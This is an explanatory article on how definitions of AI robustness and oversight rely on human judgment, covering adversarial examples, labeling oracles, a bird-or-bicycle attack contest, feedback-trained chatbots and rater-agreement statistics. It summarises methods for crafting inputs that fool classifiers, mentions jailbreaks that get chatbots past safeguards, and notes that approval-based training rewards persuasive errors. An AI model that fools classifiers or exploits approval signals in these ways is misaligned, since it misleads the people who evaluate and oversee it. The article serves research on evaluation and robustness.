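# Human judgment as the reference standard in definitions of AI robustness and oversight

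## What it means to define correctness by human judgment

In AI safety, human judgment is often the reference standard, which means that researchers score a system's output against people's judgments or labels, whether or not those are true. Nobody has a formula for what makes a picture a picture of a cat or an explanation a good one, but people recognize both without much trouble. So researchers, companies and lawmakers write definitions that depend on a person's judgment.

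An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err, often a slightly altered version of one the model handles correctly. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the standard illustration, in which a classifier mistakes a panda for a gibbon after a change to the pixels too small for an ordinary image file to store. Under one common definition, an image classifier is robust if its answer stays the same after any change that nobody would notice.

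A similar definition guides the training of chatbots. In training on human feedback, raters (people who score or compare items under given instructions) read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A separate model learns to predict their picks, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. In effect, a good answer is one that a careful reader would approve. This standard becomes harder to apply as the work gets harder to check, as with a long computer program that a reader could not check in an afternoon. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided, for instance by having two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

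The law also uses human judgment as a standard. *California SB 243* (2025) requires the operator of a companion chatbot to display a clear notice that the chatbot is artificial if it would otherwise mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human.

To turn any of these definitions into a test, somebody has to decide who judges, what question the judges answer and under what conditions, how to combine their answers, and how much agreement is enough.

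### Five choices, with a cat and a headache

Two cases show how much depends on these decisions. In the first, Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs of cats so that classifiers labeled them as dogs, changing each pixel's brightness by up to 32 steps on a 255-step scale. The added pattern is visible on a good screen, but people with time to look generally still see a cat. The second case is hypothetical. Someone who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache, and the chatbot replies, fluently and kindly, that an occasional dose is fine for most people.

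The choice of judge hardly matters for naming the cat, because almost any adult can do it. It matters more for the pattern, which a photo retoucher will spot sooner than somebody glancing at a phone. It may decide whether the ibuprofen answer counts as correct. A lay reader sees nothing wrong with that answer, but a pharmacist sees that the chatbot never asked about kidney disease or about diuretics, which can injure the kidneys when combined with the other two drugs.

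The result also depends on which question the experimenter asks. If the question is whether the altered photograph looks different from the original, attentive viewers will say yes, and the change falls outside any definition based on what people would not notice. If the question is which animal the photograph shows, they will say a cat, and the same change counts as harmless. *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) collected definitions of both kinds from earlier work. One described adversarial inputs as "undetectable by humans", and another as inputs that people place in one class and the model in a different one. An experimenter could likewise ask raters of the ibuprofen answer which of two answers they prefer, whether every statement is true, or whether the advice is safe to act on. The chatbot's answer would probably do well on preference, barely pass on truth and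 do badly on safety.

The same judge can answer the same question differently when conditions change. When the altered cat is flashed on a screen for about a fifteenth of a second, as Elsayed and colleagues did with their images, viewers mistake it for a dog more often than they do the untouched photograph. A rater with one minute and no drug reference will judge the ibuprofen answer largely on how it is presented. Knowing the outcome also affects the verdict. *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which mock jurors assessed a therapist's handling of a patient. The therapist was called negligent by 24% of those who learned that the patient had later become violent, against 6% of those who learned that no violence had followed. Raters who heard that the ibuprofen user ended up in hospital would likely judge the answer more harshly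 too.

Someone then has to decide how to combine the answers. If ten people look at the altered cat on their phones and only one sees the pattern, the change counts as unnoticeable by majority vote, but not under a rule that requires unanimity. If seven of ten raters approve the ibuprofen answer and the three who reject it are all pharmacists, the answer passes by majority vote but fails under a rule that gives enough extra weight to expertise. A researcher could also report the label distribution, which is the share of raters who chose each answer, without giving a verdict.

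The definition must also specify how much agreement it requires. Even "nobody notices" is incomplete without the panel size, because nobody out of ten is a much weaker finding than nobody out of a hundred. If each viewer independently has a 5% chance of noticing the pattern in the photograph, a panel of ten has about a 60% chance of noticing nothing (0.95^10), while a panel of a hundred has about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100). For the chatbot, 70% approval may be plenty for an answer about restaurants but is hard to defend for one about drug interactions, because a mistake there could do more harm, and the ratings do not measure that harm.

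Lawyers have dealt with such choices for far longer than computer scientists. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the article, the provider first works out whom the system is likely to meet, including people outside its target audience, and then considers an average member of that group. If the group is likely to include children or elderly people, the provider must expect less of the average member. If a coding assistant is open only to professional developers, it can count as obvious that it is an AI system. The exception applies only where there is "almost no doubt left", and the guidelines attach no percentage to this threshold. A survey would not necessarily supply one either,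 because the standard draws on EU consumer law. Under *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), the average consumer test "is not a statistical test", and national courts and authorities must use their own judgment.

### Evidence of the truth, or the truth itself

How to make the five choices depends on the purpose of the judges' answers. On the *evidence reading*, the truth is independent of what people say, and their judgments are a way of finding it. On the *defining reading*, their judgments are what make an answer correct.

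The two readings give different correct answers for a photograph in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), the written version of a keynote lecture. Goodfellow had photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading vision model of the time gave the picture a single tag, "material". His family could tell it was fruit, and their top guess was an apple, but they were not sure. On the evidence reading, the correct label is "apple" because an apple was in the bag, and the family's doubts only reflect what they could tell from the picture. On the defining reading, "fruit, probably an apple" is as correct as an answer to this picture can be.

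Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that introduced it. He treated human judgment as evidence of correctness rather than its definition. He argued that an example is adversarial because it deviates from "some absolute standard of correct behavior", not because it deviates from human perception. In object recognition, human labelers might be the best available approximation to the truth, but people make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. Goodfellow wanted machines that would ideally be harder to fool than a person, a goal that would make no sense if human perception defined the truth.

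Elsayed and colleagues, including Goodfellow, also argued that if a mistake is any departure from human output, no person can make one, since whatever a person answers is human output. Defining adversarial examples by imperceptible change has the same problem, because an alteration that changes what a person takes the picture to show has changed what the person perceives. Either definition rules out adversarial examples for humans without any experiment, yet the researchers reported one in which altered images did mislead hurried viewers. They also pointed to tasks where human output is plainly the wrong standard. A model that sorts numbers into primes and non-primes should give the right answer, which may differ from the answer of a person with a few seconds to guess.

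The argument works against a definition that equates the truth with whatever a given person says at a given moment. It is weaker against a more careful definition, on which the correct label is the one most people would give with unlimited time, because that definition already allows a single hurried viewer to be wrong. Elsayed and colleagues took a similar approach. They counted an altered image as misclassified when the answer differed from the label people had given the original, and they relied on unhurried viewers to confirm that the alteration had not turned the cat into a dog. They conceded that anyone who hopes to fool people with no time limit will need a better source of truth than human labels. The argument therefore establishes that the reference must be independent of the person being tested, but leaves open whether it must be independent of people altogether. The experiment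 did not need to settle that question for photographs of cats.

Sources still differ on whether human judgment defines ground truth. *MagNet* (2017), which proposed a defense against adversarial examples, defined the ground truth for a task as "human's prevailing judgment". *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also interpreted ground truth as how a human would classify the data, but *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks, assumed a function that gives every input its true label, without referring to people in the definition.

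### Which reading fits which task

The evidence reading suits tasks where the answer can be checked against something other than opinion. Arithmetic can show whether a number is prime, for example. Henderson and colleagues use the example of malware. An attacker can disguise a malicious program so that a detector passes it as safe, but the program is still malicious, and a panel of people who thought it looked harmless would be wrong. Whether ibuprofen endangers this patient's kidneys is the same kind of question.

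Defining correctness by human judgment suits tasks that are about human responses. If the question is whether viewers notice the pattern on the cat, or whether readers find the chatbot's reply kind, their responses are the facts under study.

Much of what AI systems produce falls under both. The ibuprofen answer makes a claim about pharmacology in a tone meant for a worried person, and a single approval score mixes the two. Henderson and colleagues name dialogue, text summarization and sentiment analysis as ambiguous settings where researchers use people as a stand-in for an ideal model. Even object recognition is less clear-cut than in the apple example. Elsayed and colleagues observe that an altered photograph probably no longer corresponds to any real scene, which makes its true class philosophically difficult to define.

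Scalable oversight makes little sense unless human judgment is evidence of correctness rather than its definition. If a careful reader's approval made a program correct, then a program with a flaw that every careful reader missed would be correct, and oversight would have no error to find. Training on human feedback, by contrast, in effect treats approval as the definition when approval is the only signal. It rewards a persuasive error exactly as it rewards a correct answer, even though its designers may well believe that raters only approximate the truth.

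The two readings also interpret disagreement between raters differently. In the ibuprofen example, seven raters approved the answer and three pharmacists rejected it. If the question was whether the advice is safe for this patient, at least one side is wrong, and it makes sense to look for the cause of the error and correct it with better judges, more time or a drug reference. Even unanimous approval would be weak evidence of safety, since ten lay readers might all have approved. If the question was whether the reply is reassuring, it's possible that nobody is wrong, because seven people felt reassured and three did not. A researcher who records only "reassuring" loses the information about those three.

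Henderson and colleagues cite a case in which a model's score depends on whether human judgment is treated as evidence of the correct answer or as what defines it. Robin Jia and Percy Liang attacked reading-comprehension systems by adding a sentence to the end of a passage, intending to leave the correct answer unchanged. When they showed the altered passages to people, some also changed their answers. If human judgment is evidence, the added sentence misled those people as well as the models. If human judgment defines correctness, the sentence may have changed the correct answer for those passages, in which case a model that changed its answer was right to do so.

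Courts that apply a reasonable-person standard can set actual disagreement aside. In a dispute over a Scottish public contract, EU law required award criteria that all reasonably well-informed and normally diligent bidders would interpret in the same way. To show that the criteria failed this test, the losing bidder called witnesses who had understood them differently from the winner. Reed (2014), writing for a unanimous UK Supreme Court in *Healthcare at Home Limited v The Common Services Agency*, rejected the argument. The reasonable bidder is a legal standard that the court itself applies, and the law would be uncertain and decisions slow if the outcome depended on what particular bidders had understood. Reed wrote of the more familiar reasonable man that even if a party could prove its witnesses to be reasonable men, their evidence would be "beside the point".

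Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, concludes from recent experiments that ordinary people seem to understand "reasonable" as a mixture of what people commonly do and what they ought to do. A poll of how users react to a chatbot would therefore measure only part of what the word means to them. Some legal systems nonetheless give public opinion a formal role. Tobia and colleagues note that the Dutch Civil Code directs judges to consider the general public's views when they decide what is reasonable and fair.

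## How robustness definitions write in a human judge

A mathematical definition of an adversarial example requires a correct label for images that nobody has judged yet. Such definitions usually assume a labeling oracle, a function that gives the correct label for any input and generally stands for human judgment. Nobody can run this function, so researchers who apply the definition have to substitute actual people, whose judgments rarely match it exactly.

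The most common definition avoids the problem by considering only small changes to pictures that already have labels. If a classifier f labels a photograph x correctly, an altered copy x′ is adversarial when f gives it a different label and the difference between x and x′, measured by a formula on the pixels, is smaller than a bound ε. No person looks at x′. It keeps the label of x, on the assumption that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows.

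That assumption can fail even on a standard benchmark. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), researchers attacked their best model on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, and kept the 2,629 pictures that the model got wrong. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then labeled these pictures. The raters' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the clean ones. The researchers classed 727 of the attacked pictures, more than a quarter, as invalid, so a model that changes its answer on one of them has not clearly made an error.

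### An oracle without noise

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, objected that the common formula leaves out the observer who is supposed not to notice the change. They added an oracle, f₂, alongside the classifier, f₁. On their definition, x′ is an adversarial version of x when all of these hold:

- f₁(x′) ≠ f₁(x), so the classifier changes its answer
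- f₂(x′) = f₂(x), so the oracle does not
- d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)) < δ₂, so the two pictures are close by the oracle's own measure

Here g₂ extracts the features that the oracle uses for the task, d₂ measures the distance between them, and δ₂ is a small bound. Someone reading a handwritten zero ignores the background, so a background change that is large when measured in pixels can make almost no difference to them.

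Wang and colleagues also pointed out that most earlier work had assumed, without saying so, that the oracle gives the same label, with probability 1, to any two pictures it finds similar. Under that assumption, a researcher doesn't need to check whether the oracle's label changes between two similar pictures.

The oracle in this definition is "noise-free", has finite knowledge and serves a single task. For images, it is often a group of human annotators. The formula treats the group as one function that always gives the same answer for a given picture, which rules out mistakes and disagreements among annotators. Wang and colleagues left noisy oracles to future work. The noise-free assumption fits better with another of their examples, malicious PDF files, where the oracle is a virtual machine that runs the file to see whether it does harm.

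They also cite neuroscience, because the brain re-represents an image in several stages before categorizing it. This supports the idea that a viewer judges similarity by features rather than pixels. But it does not show that two viewers use the same features, which a single d₂ for the whole group requires.

### Any picture that looks real

Wang and colleagues still compare x′ with an original, but Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) dropped that comparison in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. They count an image as an unrestricted adversarial example if it lies in the oracle's domain and the classifier's label differs from the oracle's, o(x) ≠ f(x). The domain should contain every image that looks realistic to humans. They had in mind an attacker who manufactures a new stop sign instead of putting stickers on an existing one. The new sign's font and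 size can differ from those of any existing sign as long as people still read it as a stop sign.

This requires the human judge to decide both whether the picture looks real and what it shows. Because there is no original image to supply a label, Song and colleagues had to ask people for one. They trained an image generator to draw a requested class, such as a handwritten 3, and searched its output for drawings that a classifier got wrong. Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then labeled each drawing, and the majority answer was treated as correct. Workers could click "N/A" if a picture was not legitimate or belonged to no class. In a trial on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the official labels.

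One of the classifiers Song and colleagues attacked came with a mathematical guarantee that pixel changes within a set bound could fool it on at most 5.8% of digits. They report that 88.8% of their drawings succeeded against it, but they did not claim to have broken the guarantee, which covered only small changes. They constructed the drawings so that the classifier got every one wrong, which means 88.8% is the share in which most workers saw the digit the generator was supposed to draw. For drawings meant as a 1, the share was only 57.3%. The count is also narrower than the definition. If workers read an intended 1 as a 7 and the classifier answered 4, they counted the drawing as a failed attack even though the model and the oracle disagreed.

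The 99.6% figure also calls for some caution. Song and colleagues chose digits and a task of sorting faces by gender because workers would find them less ambiguous than clothing or the objects in CIFAR-10. A majority vote of five workers may be less reliable for those more ambiguous images.

### A class for pictures nobody can label

An oracle defined only on realistic images assigns no label to a smudge. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines its oracle on all inputs and adds a "garbage class", ⊥, for those that people would consider impossible to label. Under the broadest definition the paper discusses, an input is adversarial if an attacker made it and the classifier's answer differs from the oracle's. A digit classifier can only answer with a digit, so every patch of static an attacker submits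 would count as a successful attack. The paper's stated goal avoids this by requiring the classifier to agree with the oracle only on inputs to which the oracle assigns a class other than ⊥.

In their experiment, they altered handwritten digits so that people would read a different digit, and simulated the oracle with 40 raters. Each rater labeled 100 digits, half of them untouched. An alteration counted as successful if more than 70% of raters agreed on a label other than the original. The threshold hardly mattered for untouched digits, since all raters agreed on 98 out of 100 of them and over 90% agreed on each of the other two.

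The agreement rule mattered a good deal for altered digits. For the attack that changed only a small number of pixels, Tramèr and colleagues report that raters agreed on a new digit for 55 of 100 pictures, agreed on the original for 34 and reached no consensus on 18. Those figures add up to 107, so at least one of them is wrong. The rule also changes within the paper. The threshold is "more than" 70% in the method and "at least 70%" in the results, and when the researchers compared models with people, they used the plurality, meaning the most common answer whatever its share. If 40% of raters see a 3, 35% see an 8 and the rest see a 5, the plurality label is 3, but the 70% rule gives no label.

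Each verdict also came from far fewer than 40 people. Forty people each judged 50 altered digits, which makes 2,000 judgments. There were at least 250 altered digits, so each got at most about eight judgments on average. The formal oracle has a value for a picture that people find illegible, but none for a split, such as when half the judges read a picture as a 3 and half as an 8.

### The most common answer

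*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing whether altered images look unaltered to people, starts from the disagreement among people labeling images. P_H(y | x) is the distribution of labels that people give image x. An altered image x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions. The most common human label must be the same for x′ as for x, and the classifier must give x′ a different label. The average human rating of how modified x′ looks must also be within a tolerance Δ of the average for unaltered images. The paper's own study of human raters set Δ at 0.2.

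They also assume that the original has exactly one correct label and that the classifier assigned it. Otherwise an attacker could claim success by leaving a misclassified picture unchanged, or by moving the model from one acceptable label to another. The definition doesn't cover images made from scratch, like Song and colleagues' digits, because they have no original.

Taking the most common answer discards most of the information in the distribution. Suppose 95% of people call a photograph a cat, and after the alteration 40% say cat, 35% dog and 25% fox. The most common label is still "cat", so the alteration counts as preserving the picture's meaning even though most people no longer see a cat. Averaging the ratings also discards information. If one rater in ten scores the altered image two points higher and nobody else changes their score, the average moves by 0.2 and stays within the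 tolerance.

Fazlija and colleagues deliberately compare the altered picture x′ with the dataset the originals came from rather than with an ideal natural photograph. Many pictures in ImageNet, the dataset they used, are old, with low resolution and odd lighting, and an altered picture may share those oddities. Whether a change counts as imperceptible therefore depends on how strange the unaltered pictures already look.

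### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) turned the idea into rules for a public contest with prizes. Defenders would submit classifiers that tell birds from bicycles. Attackers would have full access to the code and could use any picture they liked to try to make the classifiers fail. Because an attack need not start from a labeled picture, people have to judge each one.

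At least three raters look at each picture and decide whether it is unambiguously a bird, unambiguously a bicycle, or ambiguous or not obvious. Their form asks separately whether the picture contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle, and a rater who answers "definitely yes" also declares confidence that no other rater will guess "no". Raters then outline the largest bird or bicycle and state whether it is complete, unobstructed and real. The picture counts only if every rater gives a definite answer to both questions and the object takes up at least half of the image and is not cut off, partly hidden, or a toy or painting.

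The classifier also has three possible answers: bird, bicycle or abstain. It makes a confident mistake if it names one class when the raters have unanimously named the other, and one such mistake breaks it. Abstaining on an attack never counts as a mistake. The first classifier to go unbroken for 90 days while a prize was offered for breaking it would win half the prize pool.

A classifier that always abstained would never be defeated, so models must pass an eligibility test on a private set of clean pictures. Brown and colleagues describe this test in three ways. In the main text, a model must reach 80% accuracy on the set. In one appendix it may abstain on at most 20% of the set, and in another it must obtain "perfect accuracy on 80%" of it. A model that answers every picture and gets 15% wrong would pass the first two versions, but it would fail the third if that version requires a model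 to be right whenever it answers.

Defenders who think the raters have passed an ambiguous picture can appeal to a review board of researchers, which either asks more raters or decides for itself. Attackers can appeal a rejection only in exceptional cases, because the organizers expected them to find it easier to upload a similar picture. The board can also overrule the raters without an appeal if it publicly explains why. Before it pays the defender's prize, it re-examines every attack and confirms that the rejected ones were invalid. The contest's final human judge is therefore a committee of experts, and the raters, who must be unanimous, screen the pictures first.

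The full contest most likely never ran. The organizers planned to open it once somebody had conclusively beaten three fixed attacks in a warm-up round, as Brown and Olsson explained in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (2018). In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered a model that scored 100% on every warm-up test. On the front page of the contest's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, the organizers still write that they are verifying this entry and "preparing to launch" the full version, and they mention neither a launch nor a cancellation. The code last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a third-party listing of the repository.

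The warm-up attacks were all small pixel changes, rotations or shifts of pictures with known labels, so raters did not need to judge the results. Raters had helped to build the dataset, but they apparently never used the procedure for judging an attacker's pictures.

### What a threshold does

How well that procedure would have worked depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose 95% of people would call one picture a bird, and only 60% would call another one a bird. If raters answer independently, a panel accepts each picture as a bird with these probabilities:

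| Rule | 95% would say "bird" | 60% would say "bird" |
|---|---|---|
| All of three raters | 86% | 22% |
| All of five raters | 77% | 8% |
| All of ten raters | 60% | 0.6% |
| Seven or more of ten | 99.9% | 38% |
| Eight or more of ten | 99% | 17% |

A panel of three raters that must be unanimous still accepts the doubtful picture more than one time in five (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). Adding raters lowers that rate but makes the panel more likely to reject the clear picture, which a panel of ten would do 40% of the time.

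A rule based on a share of the panel separates the doubtful picture from the clear one more reliably as the panel grows. With a hundred raters, a 70% rule would accept the doubtful picture only about 2% of the time and the clear one almost always. With ten raters the rule is still lenient, and its exact wording matters. "At least 70%" requires seven raters and would accept the doubtful picture 38% of the time, while "more than 70%" requires eight and lowers that to 17%. Tramèr and colleagues used both phrases for what they presented as one rule.

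Attackers make this worse because they have a reason to look for doubtful pictures. The contest would have allowed a team ten attacks a day. If a team sent ten near-copies of the doubtful picture, each to a fresh panel of three, there would be a 91% chance (1 − 0.784¹⁰) that at least one panel would unanimously call it a bird. The requirement that raters be definite would lower that figure. The defender could also appeal, an option that exists because a small panel can unanimously pass a picture that many people would dispute.

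### Pictures outside the definition

Brown and Olsson discarded disputed pictures, such as a bird riding a bicycle, an aerial view of a park and random noise, because they wanted the contest to be "as easy as possible for the defenders". This makes the test fair, since nobody can fault a model for its answer to a picture that has no agreed answer. It also means that the specification places no requirement on such pictures, although a deployed system will encounter them. For example, the contest rules don't penalize a classifier that confidently labels random noise as a bird.

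The contest excludes more than disputed pictures. It would reject a photograph in which a parked van hides a bicycle's back wheel, even if every rater agreed that the photograph showed a bicycle. Brown and colleagues motivated their goal of no confident mistakes with the example of a self-driving car that predicts with high confidence that nobody is in front of it. A classifier could have won their prize without being tested on partly hidden bicycles, which are common in images from a car's camera.

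A stricter specification could require the model to abstain when raters disagree. Somebody would then have to set another threshold for how much disagreement requires abstention, and the model would have to match people's doubts as well as their answers.

Defenders of narrow definitions reply that researchers can at least test a narrow guarantee. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast altered images with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot past its safeguards to produce harmful content. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the change is small and the label is wrong. For a jailbreak, somebody has to decide whether the output is harmful. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and people without expertise struggle to tell whether supposed bomb instructions would work. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler,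 Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add that raters may disagree about harm and that some answers are hard to classify, such as one that complies with the request but is incorrect. They recommend testing one kind of harm at a time. A single score that mixes toxicity with copyright, for example, can make a model look weak under attack when its developers never tried to stop it from reproducing existing text.

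Rando and colleagues call robustness to small pixel changes a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness in general. They note that this problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and argue that a field that cannot solve carefully scoped problems has little hope of solving vaguer ones. This is a good argument for carefully scoped tests, because failing one is enough to show that a model is not robust. For example, a classifier that calls an obvious bird a bicycle is not robust, regardless of how people would label the pictures that the test left out.

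It is less convincing as a reason to trust a model that passes. Even the "necessary" part holds only when the changes are too small to alter what people see, and that was not clearly true of the 727 invalid CIFAR-10 pictures. Rando and colleagues themselves ask researchers to state whether a paper is about real-world security or scientific understanding, and recommend narrow, formal problems for the latter. Someone deciding whether to deploy a classifier would also need to know what share of its everyday inputs the test excluded and how the classifier handles those inputs.

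## Measuring how far raters agree

A rule for accepting a picture, whether it requires three unanimous raters or 70% of a larger panel, is useful only if the answers depend mainly on the picture rather than on who happens to be judging. Researchers check this by having several people judge the same items and measuring inter-rater agreement, which is how often, or how closely, their judgments match.

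The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to compute and understand, but it does not account for agreement by chance. Two raters who each tossed a coin to label pictures "bird" or "bicycle" would agree on about half of them. If each instead picked "bird" at random nine times out of ten, they would agree on about 82% (0.9² + 0.1²).

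### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960), subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_a is the share of items on which the raters agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Agreement below chance gives a negative value, and the lowest possible value depends on p_e. According to the University of York notes *Measurement in Health and Disease*, only values between 0 and 1 have a useful meaning.

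Cohen's kappa defines chance agreement, p_e, as the agreement expected if both raters used each label at their usual rate but ignored the item. If one rater flags a share a of all items and the other a share b, then p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa suits two raters who both label every item using unordered categories.

Joseph Fleiss extended the idea to larger panels in 1971 by counting pairs of raters. If r people rate an item and r_k of them choose category k, the share of pairs that agree on the item is the sum of r_k(r_k − 1) over all categories, divided by r(r − 1). When seven of ten raters approve the chatbot's ibuprofen answer, 53% of the pairs agree. The average of this share over all items is p_a. To get p_e, Fleiss pooled everyone's labels and added up the squares of the categories' overall shares. Gwet points out in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence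 of high agreement* (2008) that this pooling makes Fleiss' kappa an extension of an older coefficient, Scott's pi, and not of Cohen's kappa. Pooling also allows different items to have different raters, provided that every item has the same number of them.

Krippendorff's alpha drops even that condition. It measures disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item. D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. The researcher chooses how much each disagreement counts. For unordered labels, every mismatch counts as 1. For numerical scores, the usual choice is the squared difference, so on a five-point harm scale a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5. The formula works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, but it excludes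 items with only one rating because that rating can't be compared with another of the same item.

In one example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six of them. Their twenty labels consist of fourteen 0s and six 1s, so alpha is 1 − (19 × 4)/(14 × 6), or about 0.095. Sixty percent agreement is barely better than chance here because both observers mostly answer 0. In another example, four observers rate twelve items on a scale from 1 to 5, with seven ratings missing. Alpha is 0.74 if all mismatches count equally and 0.85 if they are weighted by the squared difference between ratings, since many of the mismatches are between neighboring values.

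### Scores instead of categories

For numerical scores, researchers often use an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items. It has no separate term for chance, but if raters scored at random, the correlation would be close to zero because their scores would show no consistent differences between items.

Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, described six versions of it and applied them all to the same small dataset, in which four judges scored six targets. The results ran from 0.17 to 0.91. The version for consistency asks whether the judges put the targets in the same order with the same spacing:

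ICC = (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1)EMS)

BMS measures how much the targets' average scores differ, EMS measures the variation left over after accounting for targets and judges, and k is the number of judges. With values of 11.24, 1.02 and 4, consistency is 0.71. The agreement version also counts differences in harshness between judges as error. The judges in the example differed a lot in harshness, which adds about 21 to the denominator and lowers the result to 0.29. Both figures are for a single judge. For the average of all four judges, consistency rises to 0.91 and agreement to 0.62.

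Shrout and Fleiss held that consistency can be the right concept for raters, though the statistician John Bartko had argued that it never is. If the same judges score everything, a judge who is always two points harsh does not affect how the scores correlate with anything else. Harshness does matter when there is a pass mark. If an answer needs a 7 to pass and each answer goes to one judge, some answers will fail only because they went to a strict one. A safety test of that kind needs the version of the intraclass correlation that measures agreement, and its report needs to name the version, which Shrout and Fleiss complained that researchers often failed to do.

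### When unsafe answers are rare

Suppose two raters check 100 chatbot answers for unsafe content and agree on 92 of them. If each rater flags 50 answers, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.84. If each flags only 6, chance agreement is 0.06² + 0.94², or about 89%, and kappa falls to 0.29. The table adds a rater who approves every answer without reading it, and AC1, a coefficient that Gwet proposed as an alternative to kappa.

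| Two raters, 100 answers | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each flags 50, both flag 46 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Each flags 6, both flag 2 | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| One flags 6, the other flags none | 94% | 0.00 | 0.94 |

When two raters each flag 6 of 100 answers as unsafe and have only 2 flagged answers in common, they agree on 92% of the answers. Nearly all of that agreement concerns the 90 answers that neither flagged. They agree on only 2 of the 10 answers that at least one of them flagged, so the 92% figure is nearly useless to someone who wants to find unsafe answers. If one rater flagged nothing, without reading any of the answers, agreement would rise to 94%.

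Gwet argued that kappa is the misleading figure. In Gwet's example, two raters decide whether each of 125 people has some trait. They agree that 118 have it and disagree about the other seven. Their agreement is 94.4%, yet Scott's pi is −0.03, as if they had done slightly worse than chance. Gwet objected that raters guess only some of the time, whereas pi and kappa calculate chance agreement as if every rating were a guess. Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps kappa's formula but estimates how much guessing took place. With two categories, and p as the average share of items that raters put in one of them, the estimated probability that somebody guessed is 4p(1 − p). A guess produces agreement half the time, so chance agreement, p_e, is 2p(1 − p). In the example, p_e is about 5% and AC1 is 0.94.

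Another argument for Gwet's side is that kappa can give equally skilled raters very different scores, which seems unfair. Suppose two raters are each right 95% of the time, on safe and unsafe answers alike, and make their errors independently. They agree on 90.5% of answers however common the unsafe ones are. By Gwet's formulas, their kappa is 0.81 if half the answers are unsafe but only 0.14 if 1% are.

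However, their flags are much less informative when unsafe answers are rare. If 100 of 10,000 answers are unsafe, each rater would flag 95 unsafe answers and 495 safe ones, so about five in six flags would be false alarms. A kappa of 0.14 reasonably describes how poorly these raters separate unsafe answers from safe ones in that set.

AC1 also has a serious weakness when harms are rare, since it gives 0.94 to the pair in which one rater approves everything. Even in Gwet's own example, one rater thought two people lacked the trait and the other thought five different people did. If lacking the trait meant being dangerous, the raters would not have agreed on any dangerous case. Gwet's model assumes that every rating that isn't a guess is correct, and that raters are equally accurate on both categories. Raters of rare harms could easily violate the second assumption by judging harmless answers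 almost perfectly while missing most of the harmful ones.

For rare harms, kappa is the safer single number to report, but the full two-by-two table of ratings is better than any coefficient. Researchers can also add suspected unsafe answers to the sample to learn more about how raters handle them, but the resulting kappa would measure agreement on that sample, not on the chatbot's everyday answers.

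### Averaging several raters

If single ratings are unreliable, researchers can average several of them. Reliability, in this context, is how far the scores would repeat with another set of raters. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability ρ of one:

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.4, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of five has 0.77. Reaching 0.9 takes fourteen raters. The gains shrink because averaging removes only the raters' individual errors, and averaging the first few scores removes most of those.

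Shrout and Fleiss used the formula to plan studies. The researcher chooses a minimum acceptable reliability, such as 0.75 or 0.80, and solves for the number of raters. They recommended starting from the lower confidence limit of a pilot study's reliability estimate instead of the estimate itself, which can require many more raters. If a pilot gives an estimate of 0.4 with a lower limit of 0.3, reaching 0.9 takes 21 raters instead of 14.

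They also warned against reporting the reliability of an average and then drawing conclusions about individual raters. In a 1972 study of interpersonal warmth, 30 observers rated 15 people, and the average ratings had a reliability of 0.90. The researcher then generalized to single observers, whose reliability was below 0.30. A company would make the same mistake if it validated a harm scale with a panel of 30 and then had one moderator apply it to each message.

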